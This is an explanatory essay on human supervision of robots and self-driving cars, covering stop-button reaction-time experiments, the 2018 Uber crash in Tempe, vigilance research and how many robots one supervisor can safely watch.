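Helander and Karwan describe an early experiment in Japan by Sugimoto and colleagues. Eleven people, seven of them male students, each used a hand-held panel and held down the button that should have made a robot rise. The robot moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average they stopped it after 0.53 seconds. Sugimoto's team used 1.42 seconds, two standard deviations above that average, to represent a slow response.

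Helander and Karwan write that these people stopped the robot by letting go of the button, but according to the shorter conference paper, they pushed a stop button. If they let go, the result resembles the use of an enabling device and includes no time for reaching, so a supervisor who had to reach for a red button would take longer.

The 1.42 seconds is also less of an upper limit than it appears, because the real times probably had a long tail of slow responses. If the times followed a bell curve, only about 2% would be longer than 1.42 seconds. But a bell curve with this average and spread would also put more than a tenth of the responses before the robot had moved, which is impossible for a reaction. Eleven people are too few to show how long the tail was.

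Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a robot arm moved back and forth in a straight line between a starting point and a target 20 to 30 times. In three of those movements, at random points, it overshot the target, and the men had to hit a palm-sized button. They had practised on two overshoots beforehand.

| Arm speed | Average reaction time | Average overrun distance |
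|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 400 ms | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | about 310 ms | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | about 250 ms | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted faster to the faster arm because the overshoot was easier to see. The arm still travelled farther before they pressed, because their quicker reactions didn't make up for its extra speed. A straight line through the distances corresponds to about 3.5 centimetres of overshoot plus the distance the arm travels in 0.16 seconds. This may mean that the men needed to see the arm go a few centimetres too far and then pressed almost at once. A delay of 0.16 seconds is close to the limit of human reaction time, which suggests that they were ready to press.

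*Safe Speed Limit of Robot Arm During Teaching and Maintenance Work*, a Korean experiment of 1993, points the other way on speed.

In *Safe Speed Limit of Robot Arm During Teaching and Maintenance Work*, reaction times depended on the type of failure and on which joint moved, and people reacted fastest to the joint that extended the arm towards the workpiece. They reacted slightly more slowly as the arm moved faster, so faster movement may be easier to notice only when the person knows exactly where the arm should stop, as in Helander's pilot.

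People can also misjudge slow robots. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi, who asked students to stand at the closest distance they considered safe while an arm approached. The median distance was 1.3 centimetres at 14 cm/s and 19.5 centimetres at 46 cm/s. In Helander's pilot, an arm moving at about the lower speed travelled 6 centimetres before the average press, so it would have reached a student standing at the median distance. At the higher speed, the median distance left enough room for an average response. The two experiments used different robots and tasks, and Helander and Karwan doubt that students in a laboratory judge danger as workers would.

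*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) measured only how long people took to reach the stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held three fingers on a touch pad while they watched a robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of the pad and pressed a stop button on the same hand-held panel. The timer started when they let go, so the measurement excluded the time they spent noticing the fault and deciding to act.

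Each man made 60 timed stops, with the button in ten positions and two sizes. Average reach times ran from 0.11 seconds, for a large button on the front of the panel, to 0.17 seconds, for a small one on the left side. In the extra 0.06 seconds, a robot travels about 1.5 centimetres at 25 cm/s and 6 centimetres at 1 m/s. Putting the button in the better place takes almost no effort. However, the reach times give little indication of how soon a supervisor would notice that something was wrong.

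*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) came closer to ordinary working conditions. Five students and four industrial workers responded to unexpected robot movements while Beauchamp varied the lighting, the noise, the contrast between robot and background, and the difficulty of a simultaneous task. The robot travelled farther before they responded when the other task was more complex or when the movement began at the edge of their field of view. It also travelled farther in dim light of 10 lux, but brightening the room beyond 100 lux did not shorten the distance further. Low contrast had a larger effect when the robot was moving fast.

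All these reaction times come from cases where someone pressed the switch, so an average can look good even if some dangerous movements drew no response. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* makes this point about the research of the period and argues that the real problem may be whether a busy technician notices the movement.

*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* was designed to measure how often people failed to respond as well as how far the robot travelled. Nine men aged 20 to 30, none of whom worked in robot programming or maintenance, watched an industrial arm and pressed a button when it went past its expected stopping point. Estimating how often people fail to respond takes far more trials than timing their responses. If people miss one dangerous movement in 100, an experiment with 100 such movements has more than a one-in-three chance of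 recording no misses.

The reaction times allow a rough estimate of the chance of a late response, but not of a wrong decision. There is little evidence on either. The literature search in *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only 11 studies of human performance around robots.

### From reaction times to distances

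Multiplying the robot's speed by the response time gives the overrun distance, if the speed stays constant. The table uses Sugimoto's average and slow responses:

| Robot speed | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | 7 cm | 20 cm |
| 17 cm/s | 9 cm | 24 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 13 cm | 36 cm |
| 1 m/s | 53 cm | 1.42 m |

The three lower speeds are different proposals for how fast an arm should move while someone programs it at close range. Japanese guidance recommended 14 cm/s based on Sugimoto's experiment. A worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm, and at that speed even a slow response would stop it in time. Beauchamp assumed the same viewing distance and recommended at most 17 cm/s near robots without a dead-man switch (an older name for an enabling device).

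The American and international standards settled on a speed limit of 25 cm/s, which ISO 10218 still uses. Helander and Karwan call it "clearly arbitrary" and write that members of the standards committees recognized this. At that speed, a robot travels 36 centimetres during a slow response, more than the assumed viewing distance. However, the Korean experiment's own measurements of overrun distance also led to a limit of about 25 cm/s.

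A robot trying out a learned policy, by contrast, moves by itself, at whatever speed the policy and the laboratory's limits allow. Mobile robots that share a corridor with people may need to move at roughly walking pace, about 1 m/s. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* tested an industrial mobile robot that passed people at 0.35 to 1.7 m/s, with gaps of 60 to 120 centimetres. That robot wasn't collecting data, but AutoRT's robots also moved through offices where people were walking.

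If such a robot swerved towards someone at 1.7 m/s, it would travel 90 centimetres during an average response and 2.4 metres during a slow one. At 0.35 m/s, the distances would be 19 and 50 centimetres. A supervisor might prevent a collision at the lower speed at any of the gaps tested, if the robot also braked quickly. At the higher speed, even an average response would be too late at the smaller gaps.

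The robot's stopping distance adds to this. It depends on the speed, the load and how far the arm is stretched out, so manufacturers measure it for each model. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* graphs these figures. To allow for a single fault, Epson tells users to add 500 milliseconds to the stopping time and to assume that each joint travels all the way to its mechanical end stop. An arm that kept moving at 1 m/s would cover another half metre in those 500 milliseconds. A wireless stop request, as in HELP, can further delay the point at which the robot starts to slow down.

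### Why supervisors may be slower or faster than the experiments suggest

The people in these experiments knew the robot would misbehave. In Helander's pilot, between one in ten and one in seven movements went past the target. Collins told the men the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions, and gave each 20 practice stops. Helander and Karwan acknowledge that frequent test signals soon stop being unexpected.

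Drivers react faster when they expect to brake. Green, in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, compared many studies of braking and estimated that drivers take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to react when they fully expect the signal, about 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected event, such as the car in front braking, and about 1.5 seconds for a real surprise. If surprise also doubled the reaction times in Helander's pilot, they would be 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. This is only a rough guide, because braking a car and pressing a stop button are different movements.

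The task was also simpler than supervising a learning robot. Each man in Helander's pilot watched one arm move along one line towards a known target, so any movement past the target was wrong. A learning robot may reach for a cup in a different way each time, and the supervisor has no marked point beyond which the movement becomes dangerous. Safe and dangerous movements therefore overlap more, which in signal detection theory means a smaller d′. Supervisors may also be labelling an episode or resetting a scene, and Beauchamp's results suggest that such tasks slow them down. The experiments also did not resemble a long shift in which almost nothing goes wrong.

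The effect of age is harder to assess. Most of Sugimoto's subjects were students, and Collins tested nobody over 30. In MIT's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, younger drivers detected hazards nearly twice as fast as older ones. But Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, describes a braking experiment by Olson in which younger and older drivers did equally well.

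Supervisors also have advantages that the experiments left out. The clock in Helander's pilot started when the arm passed its target, and the men had no reason to press before then. A supervisor who knows the robot may see trouble coming, for example when a gripper closes on nothing or an arm takes an odd route. If they press before the dangerous part of the movement begins, the overrun distance is zero.

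*Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* used this kind of judgement.

In that experiment, 17 people held a joystick while they watched a robot arm move past a wine glass, and let go whenever they thought the arm was on course to hit the glass. They were judging where the arm was heading, so they could respond before anything had gone wrong. The time this gains depends on how early a bad movement looks different from a good one, and on whether the supervisor is willing to act on a suspicion.

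### A red button in a dance workshop

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of three-day workshops in which professional dancers, some of them with disabilities, improvised with two Franka robot arms. When one dancer moved an arm by hand, the other arm copied the movement for a second dancer. Two team members each watched one arm, with a red emergency stop button within reach.

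The incident happened in February 2024, when the team was testing whether the robots could replay recorded movements. Someone mistakenly played one arm's recording on the other arm, which stood in a tighter space. A dancer was leaning back on cushions beside it with their prostheses off. Twelve seconds into the video, the button operator began watching the end of the arm as it sank. At 20 seconds, the dancer drew in their arms and glanced at the operator, and the person running the software made a worried noise and stood up.

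At 27 seconds the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. The operator pressed the button at 29 seconds, when the arm was close to the dancer's left thigh, and the robot stopped without hitting anyone.

The operator took about two seconds to act after the change of direction, even though her hand was already over the button and she was watching closely. That is longer than the slow response of 1.42 seconds in Sugimoto's experiment, although the video times are in whole seconds, so the real interval could have been somewhat shorter. She acted about 17 seconds after she first looked concerned. Several people in the room also reacted to the early signs, but nobody stopped the robot until it was close to the dancer.

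She may have hesitated because, by her own account, she worried about shutting the robot down while the dancer was "having a great time". A false alarm therefore had a social downside as well as a practical one. She also wasn't sure that she had pressed the button properly. Benford and colleagues suggest that operators practise beforehand to learn how the button feels. Collins's subjects had practised 20 times before the measurements began.

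In another dance at the same workshop, an arm swung down and lightly touched a dancer's back. The button operator had her hand over the button and looked distressed, but she didn't press it. She trusted the dancer's skill and thought they were taking risks on purpose. The dancer had felt the arm coming and ducked, and later called this one of their nicest moments with the robot.

Not stopping the robot counts as a miss only if the contact was dangerous, and the operator had to decide without knowing whether it was. The same movement towards someone who wasn't expecting it would have called for a stop. The team discussed who should hold the button: a robotics expert, who could better judge the robot, or a dance expert, who could better judge the dancer.

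Having a second person at the switch is standard advice for work within a robot's reach. NIOSH recommends, at a minimum, another worker who can turn off the robot in an emergency. Etherton and Collins (1990), in *Working with robots*, warn that confusion between the two people can create risk. In the February incident, the dancer looked to the operator while the operator worried about interrupting the dancer, and they didn't speak to each other before the operator pressed the button. The cushions the team had added for safety may also have made it harder for the dancer to get out of the way.

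## Staying alert when failures are rare

The people who hit stop buttons in the laboratory knew a fault was coming within minutes. A supervisor in an ordinary trial may watch for days without seeing a dangerous movement but still has to be ready for one.

Supervisors can fail to stop a robot in time for three reasons, which are often all called inattention. Vigilance loss means that the longer someone watches, the more they miss. Rare-signal misses can happen even in the first minute of a shift, because people search less thoroughly for something they seldom find. Overreliance means paying too little attention to a machine, or waiting for it to act, because it has usually worked. A break can restore vigilance, but it won't make dangerous movements more common or change a supervisor's belief that the robot will stop by itself.

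### Vigilance loss

During the Second World War, Allied aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. *Workload Transition* recounts that these observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

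Mackworth's Clock Test imitated a radar screen. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and more than one in four during each later half hour, so most of the decline came early.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such experiments that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That claim is stronger than Mackworth's figures support, since his observers still caught over 70% of the double jumps at the end. But a supervisor who missed more than a quarter of a robot's dangerous movements would protect the people around it poorly.

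People taking the Clock Test also had nothing else to do. A supervisor who resets cups and labels episodes has more varied work, which may slow the loss of vigilance, but these tasks also take the supervisor's eyes off the robot.

### Signals missed because they are rare

An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people acting as airport security staff searched mock X-ray images of luggage for target objects. People missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They also spent less time searching when targets were rare.

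Part of this effect may come from answering too fast. In later experiments, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes. A supervisor gets a second chance only if the robot is slow enough or far enough away.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs measured the problem at much lower frequencies, using millions of searches from a luggage-screening game. Players had to find 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these 30 kinds only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff attributes this to people adjusting their search to how often each particular target appears.

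If the same holds for robots, a supervisor who stops an arm twenty times a day to keep it from dropping a cup may still be poorly prepared for the one time it swings at a colleague.

Signal detection theory predicts some of these misses even for an ideal supervisor who never gets bored. In the invented example from the stop-button research, one movement in 1,000 was dangerous, and the supervisor missed about 7% of those. Suppose training makes the robot ten times safer, so that one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, and nothing else changes. β, the strength of evidence needed before pressing, rises from about 1 to about 10, and the supervisor misses 23% of the dangerous movements. In a million movements, missed dangers fall from about 67 to about 23, so the robot and supervisor together become only about three times safer.

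### Relying on a machine that usually works

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, but the argument also applies to robots. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can, leaving people to watch the automation and do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. People are bad at watching a process in which little happens, and less happens as the automation improves.

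Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. Manual skills fade without practice, and the person has to use them when something has already gone wrong. Operators in process plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to act suddenly can't prepare this way.

Engineers often install a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person. The person supervising it then can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The supervisor of a robot with a learned policy has the same problem, because nobody can follow a neural network's calculations while the arm is moving.

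Some of Bainbridge's argument fits robot learning poorly. Pressing an off switch takes much less skill than steadying a chemical plant, though teleoperating a robot out of trouble, as in *HELP*, takes a lot. Many learned policies are also still clumsy. RT-2 nearly always failed, so AutoRT's supervisors had little reason to trust it. The argument applies more strongly as the policy improves.

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested overreliance in 1993. People did two tasks by hand while a computer monitored simulated gauges and dealt with any faults. They caught far fewer of the computer's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. They did well when watching the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this and many similar experiments.

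The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on this research. It notes that complacency is lower in simple tasks, and that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. The collision is the best-documented case of a supervisor failing to stop a robot in time.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

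On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A supervisor, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. She could take control at once by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

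| Time before impact | Speed | The car's software | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | 44 mph | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Is looking down |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Is looking down |
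| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Disengages when the supervisor steers | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 mph | Is no longer in control | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's supervisors told investigators they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

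Uber chose the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software waited whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, and it gave the supervisor no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded an alert. Uber was relying on the supervisor to handle emergencies its software could not.

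The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

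The NTSB calculated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. By Green's estimates, that is longer than even a surprised driver usually needs. But this supervisor had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and on an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same street.

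She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the car, but its records showed no such activity. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue or impairment. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times.

#### What the investigators found at Uber

When the supervisor began her training, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. Uber said the new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

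The NTSB found that removing the second person took away a safeguard and gave the remaining supervisor more to do. It also faulted Uber for rarely checking its supervisors, although every car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Reviews of the footage between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 supervisors breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this supervisor's footage before the crash.

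The division testing the cars had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety. The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

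The investigators call the supervisor's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. We can't tell from one crash whether she would have watched the road if the car had failed more often, and she also broke the rules by starting a television show before the drive. But the 18 other violations make it harder to blame one person's character. We also learn little from the crash about vigilance loss in Mackworth's sense, because she wasn't trying and failing to watch the road.

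### Drivers who watched and did not act

In the same year, Volvo researchers published experiments in which drivers hit an obstacle even though they were looking at it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees on a track near Gothenburg. Each supervised a car that drove itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

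In the first experiment, the researchers gave 30 people brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked by itself. Eleven people looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person began to steer before the car braked.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver about the obstacle. The researchers explained the system's limitations and had the car remind drivers to look at the road.

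| Experiment | People | Preparation | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 16 | Two-page manual | 5 (31%) |
| Third | 60 | Classroom training about a week earlier | 16 (27%) |

All 21 people who crashed had their eyes on the obstacle. In the second experiment, the five who crashed watched the road throughout the last five seconds. None of them had touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds, whereas everyone who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel. One of the five said they were about to steer but then left it to the car.

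*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers frame by frame. Those who crashed reacted later at every stage, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Half the drivers in the third experiment had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but this made no difference to how they responded. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. About 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not.

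The drivers rated their trust after the event, so hitting or avoiding the obstacle may have affected their answers. Some said they knew it was a controlled test and that hitting the obstacle probably wasn't dangerous. On a public road, more drivers might have steered. Even so, about one driver in four crashed with the danger in plain view, mostly because they thought the car was supposed to deal with it.

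A driving simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between looking and acting. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Automation did not consistently change when drivers first looked at a hazard, but those supervising acted later than those driving by hand and came closer to a collision.

The button operator in the dance workshop also hesitated while watching the danger, but she was worried about interrupting the dancer, whereas the Volvo drivers expected the car to deal with the danger. Eye tracking would have classed both the operator and the drivers as attentive.

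### What is known about supervisors of learning robots

There is little direct evidence on how well people watch learning robots over a whole shift, and the published results for AutoRT and *HELP* provide none. To measure vigilance, a laboratory would need to count every dangerous movement, including those nobody noticed, and track the share that supervisors caught each hour.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a related decision. People supervised a simulated mobile robot that collected objects from grocery shelves, and before each attempt they could step in and take over with a joystick. They earned 3 points if the robot succeeded, lost 4 if it failed and got nothing for stepping in. If *p* is the robot's chance of success, leaving it alone earns an average of 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) points. Someone thinking only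 of the current attempt should therefore step in when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%.

A statistical model of their choices suggested that most people stepped in more often when their trust was low, especially if obstacles made the task harder. The model's estimates of trust came partly from these same choices, so the link is somewhat circular, but the estimates agreed with the trust that people reported. People decided before the arm moved, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly they would have stopped a movement already under way.

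Until someone measures robot supervisors directly, the driving research is the closest substitute. Several differences affect how well it transfers:

- **Speed and distance.** In Tempe, an attentive supervisor would have had at least two seconds to respond. A nearby robot arm can reach someone before even a perfectly alert person could stop it.
- **Line of sight.** A driver sits behind a windscreen and faces most hazards. A robot's own arm can hide its gripper, and the person at risk may be on its far side.
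- **Other tasks.** Uber's supervisors recorded unusual events with a touch or two on a tablet. Robot supervisors may spend minutes resetting a scene.
- **How often the machine fails.** The Volvo test car drove almost perfectly for half an hour. A learning robot fails often, which discourages overreliance, but most of its failures are harmless, so the dangerous ones may still be rare enough to miss.
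- **The price of a false alarm.** Stopping an arm over a table usually costs one episode, whereas braking hard in traffic can cause a crash. Robot supervisors can therefore afford to press on a weaker suspicion.

### Remedies for inattention

Choosing people carefully would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. The supervisor had passed Uber's screening, and nobody had ever disciplined her. She had also received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but it was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not for how well she watched the road.

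Training has a similarly mixed record. She had completed a course of at least three weeks that included motorized pedestrian dummies. In the Volvo experiments, people who took a class on the car's limitations crashed only slightly less often than people who had read a manual, and the groups were too small to tell whether the class helped. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) describes a man with 15 years' experience in die-casting who took a one-week robotics course. Three weeks later he entered a working robot's area, despite warnings from colleagues, and the robot fatally pinned him against a steel pole. Accident reports leave out the people whom training saved, so these cases can't show that it is useless. Bainbridge argues that supervisors of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get so little practice.

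There is better evidence that shorter shifts reduce vigilance loss. Mackworth found that observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. After the crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two hours is still much longer than Mackworth's half hour. Uber's limits also would not have helped in Tempe, where the car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, or on the Volvo track, where the obstacle appeared after 30 minutes.

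Uber also went back to two people per car. The NTSB approved, reasoning that a second person can notice a hazard and remind the first to pay attention. It did not test how much this helps. If each person independently missed a quarter of dangerous movements, only about 6% would get past both. But two people who trust the same robot won't miss things independently, and each may leave the watching to the other. At Uber, the second person's main task had been recording events on a laptop, so that person often looked at a screen.

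Cameras that track a supervisor's gaze change where people look. In the first Volvo experiment, which had no reminders, typically 11.3% of a driver's glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds. In the second, which had reminders, this fell to 7.0%, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. The second group also had more detailed instructions, which may explain part of the improvement. Uber's new cameras sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and they send a report to a manager. The chime might well have interrupted the driver in Tempe who was watching a television show. But it would not help someone who is watching the danger and expects the machine to deal with it. In a laboratory, a fixed camera also loses track of a supervisor who walks among the robots.

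Planting test faults lets supervisors see faults more often. Airports do this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. Wolfe's group found signs that brief retraining can help screeners adjust their search, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because people would stop trusting it. A laboratory may want some distrust of a robot it is testing, as long as the planted faults can't hurt anyone.

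The second Volvo experiment included something close to a planted fault. After 15 minutes the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 people did not intervene. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. One earlier failure was evidently not enough to keep everyone ready, although the experiment had no comparison group without the drift. If people adjust to how often each target appears, as Mitroff suggests, a laboratory would also have to vary the planted faults.

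Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that training, procedures, design and automation can each worsen the problem they address. Uber's tablet fits that description, because it made recording events easier and Uber then used it as a reason to remove the second person from the car.

The most direct evidence supports automatic alerts and stops. Besides Volvo's simulations, there is a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, which recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber changed its own radar frequencies to prevent interference and kept Volvo's emergency braking on when it resumed testing. The equivalent in a robot laboratory is a protective stop, which works whether or not anyone is watching.

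An alert has to come early enough for a person to act on it. In Volvo's simulations, the collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, whereas Uber's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before. Someone also has to notice when an alarm stops working, which is another dull monitoring job. Bainbridge concludes that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

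## One supervisor watching several robots

An alert supervisor can still miss a dangerous movement while watching another robot. The risk grows with the supervision ratio, the number of robots one supervisor watches. The drivers in Tempe and on the Volvo track each supervised one car, while AutoRT's supervisors each watched three to eight robots.

### Fan-out

Research on how many robots one person can manage has mostly been about getting more work out of each person. Its standard measure is fan-out, the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities:

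Fan-out = (NT + IE)/IE = NT/IE + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person needs to get the robot working well again. If a robot works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, it takes up a quarter of the person's time, so the fan-out is four. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the same result differently, noting that three 30-second interactions fit into the 90 seconds, so the person can look after three other robots before returning to the first.

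Interaction effort includes choosing which robot to help, working out what has happened to it, planning a solution and turning the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that working out what has happened limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are.

Studies disagree about whether the formula gives too many robots or too few. In the mathematical analysis and simulations of *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person manages. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long the person thinks it can. Someone who keeps checking on a robot that needs no help has less time for the others.

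Robots may also have to wait while the supervisor is busy elsewhere. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates of how many drones one person can control must account for these waits, because a long wait could lead to a system failure.

Fan-out measures productivity, not the chance of catching a sudden danger. Effectiveness usually means progress with the task, such as how fast a robot approaches its goal. A robot carrying a tray quickly towards the kitchen is fully effective by that measure, even if someone has just stepped into its path. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate neglect with a simple robot that stops and waits when it meets an obstacle, so ignoring it only wastes time.

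Neglect time is also an average. Suppose the robots in the earlier example swing an arm at someone once in 10,000 episodes. If that became ten times as common, the average neglect time would hardly change and the fan-out would still be about four.

### The chance of looking in time

Olsen and Goodrich give an example closer to the safety problem, that of a security guard whose screen shows one camera after another. Each camera gets equal time, but the guard will probably miss a fast intrusion.

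A simple calculation shows how this applies to robots. Suppose a supervisor looks at each of *m* robots in turn for *g* seconds, and a failure leaves *w* seconds in which noticing it would still help. A full round takes *m* × *g* seconds. The supervisor sees a failure in time if it starts while they are looking at that robot, or during the *w* seconds before they next look at it. If failures start at random moments:

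P(looking in time) = (*g* + *w*)/(*m* × *g*), capped at 1

With four robots and two-second looks, a round takes eight seconds. If *w* is one second, the supervisor sees a failure in time only if it starts during a particular three seconds of that round, so the chance is 37.5%.

The value of *w* is less than the time before contact because it excludes the time the supervisor takes to react and the robot takes to stop. If an arm would reach someone in 1.6 seconds, and reacting and braking together take 0.6 seconds, *w* is one second.

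The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that each robot has one dangerous failure a day.

| Robots watched | Chance of looking in time, *w* = 1 s | Chance of looking in time, *w* = 5 s | Failures not seen in time per day, *w* = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 19% | 44% | 6.5 |
| 12 | 12.5% | 29% | 10.5 |

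Going from four robots to eight doubles the number of episodes but multiplies unseen failures by 2.6, because there are more failures and the supervisor sees a smaller share of them. Slowing the robots down would lengthen *w*. Olsen and Goodrich note that it also lengthens neglect time, but each robot then gets less done.

Shorter looks also appear to help, and by the formula, looks of a third of a second would cover all four robots every time. But the formula leaves out the time it takes to move from one robot to the next, and a third of a second may be too short to tell a dangerous movement from a safe one.

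The model leaves out several things that help a supervisor:

- **Side vision:** a supervisor facing one robot may notice a sudden movement by its neighbour.
- **Sound:** a straining motor or a falling object can draw attention to a robot nobody is looking at.
- **Alarms:** software can call the supervisor to the right robot.
- **Early signs:** an odd movement several seconds before the danger makes *w* longer.

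Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It counts a failure as seen even if it starts in the last instant of a look, and it assumes that a supervisor who is looking will stop the robot, although looking did not lead the Volvo drivers who crashed to stop. It also leaves out the decline in a supervisor's vigilance over time and the time spent resetting scenes or steering one robot out of trouble.

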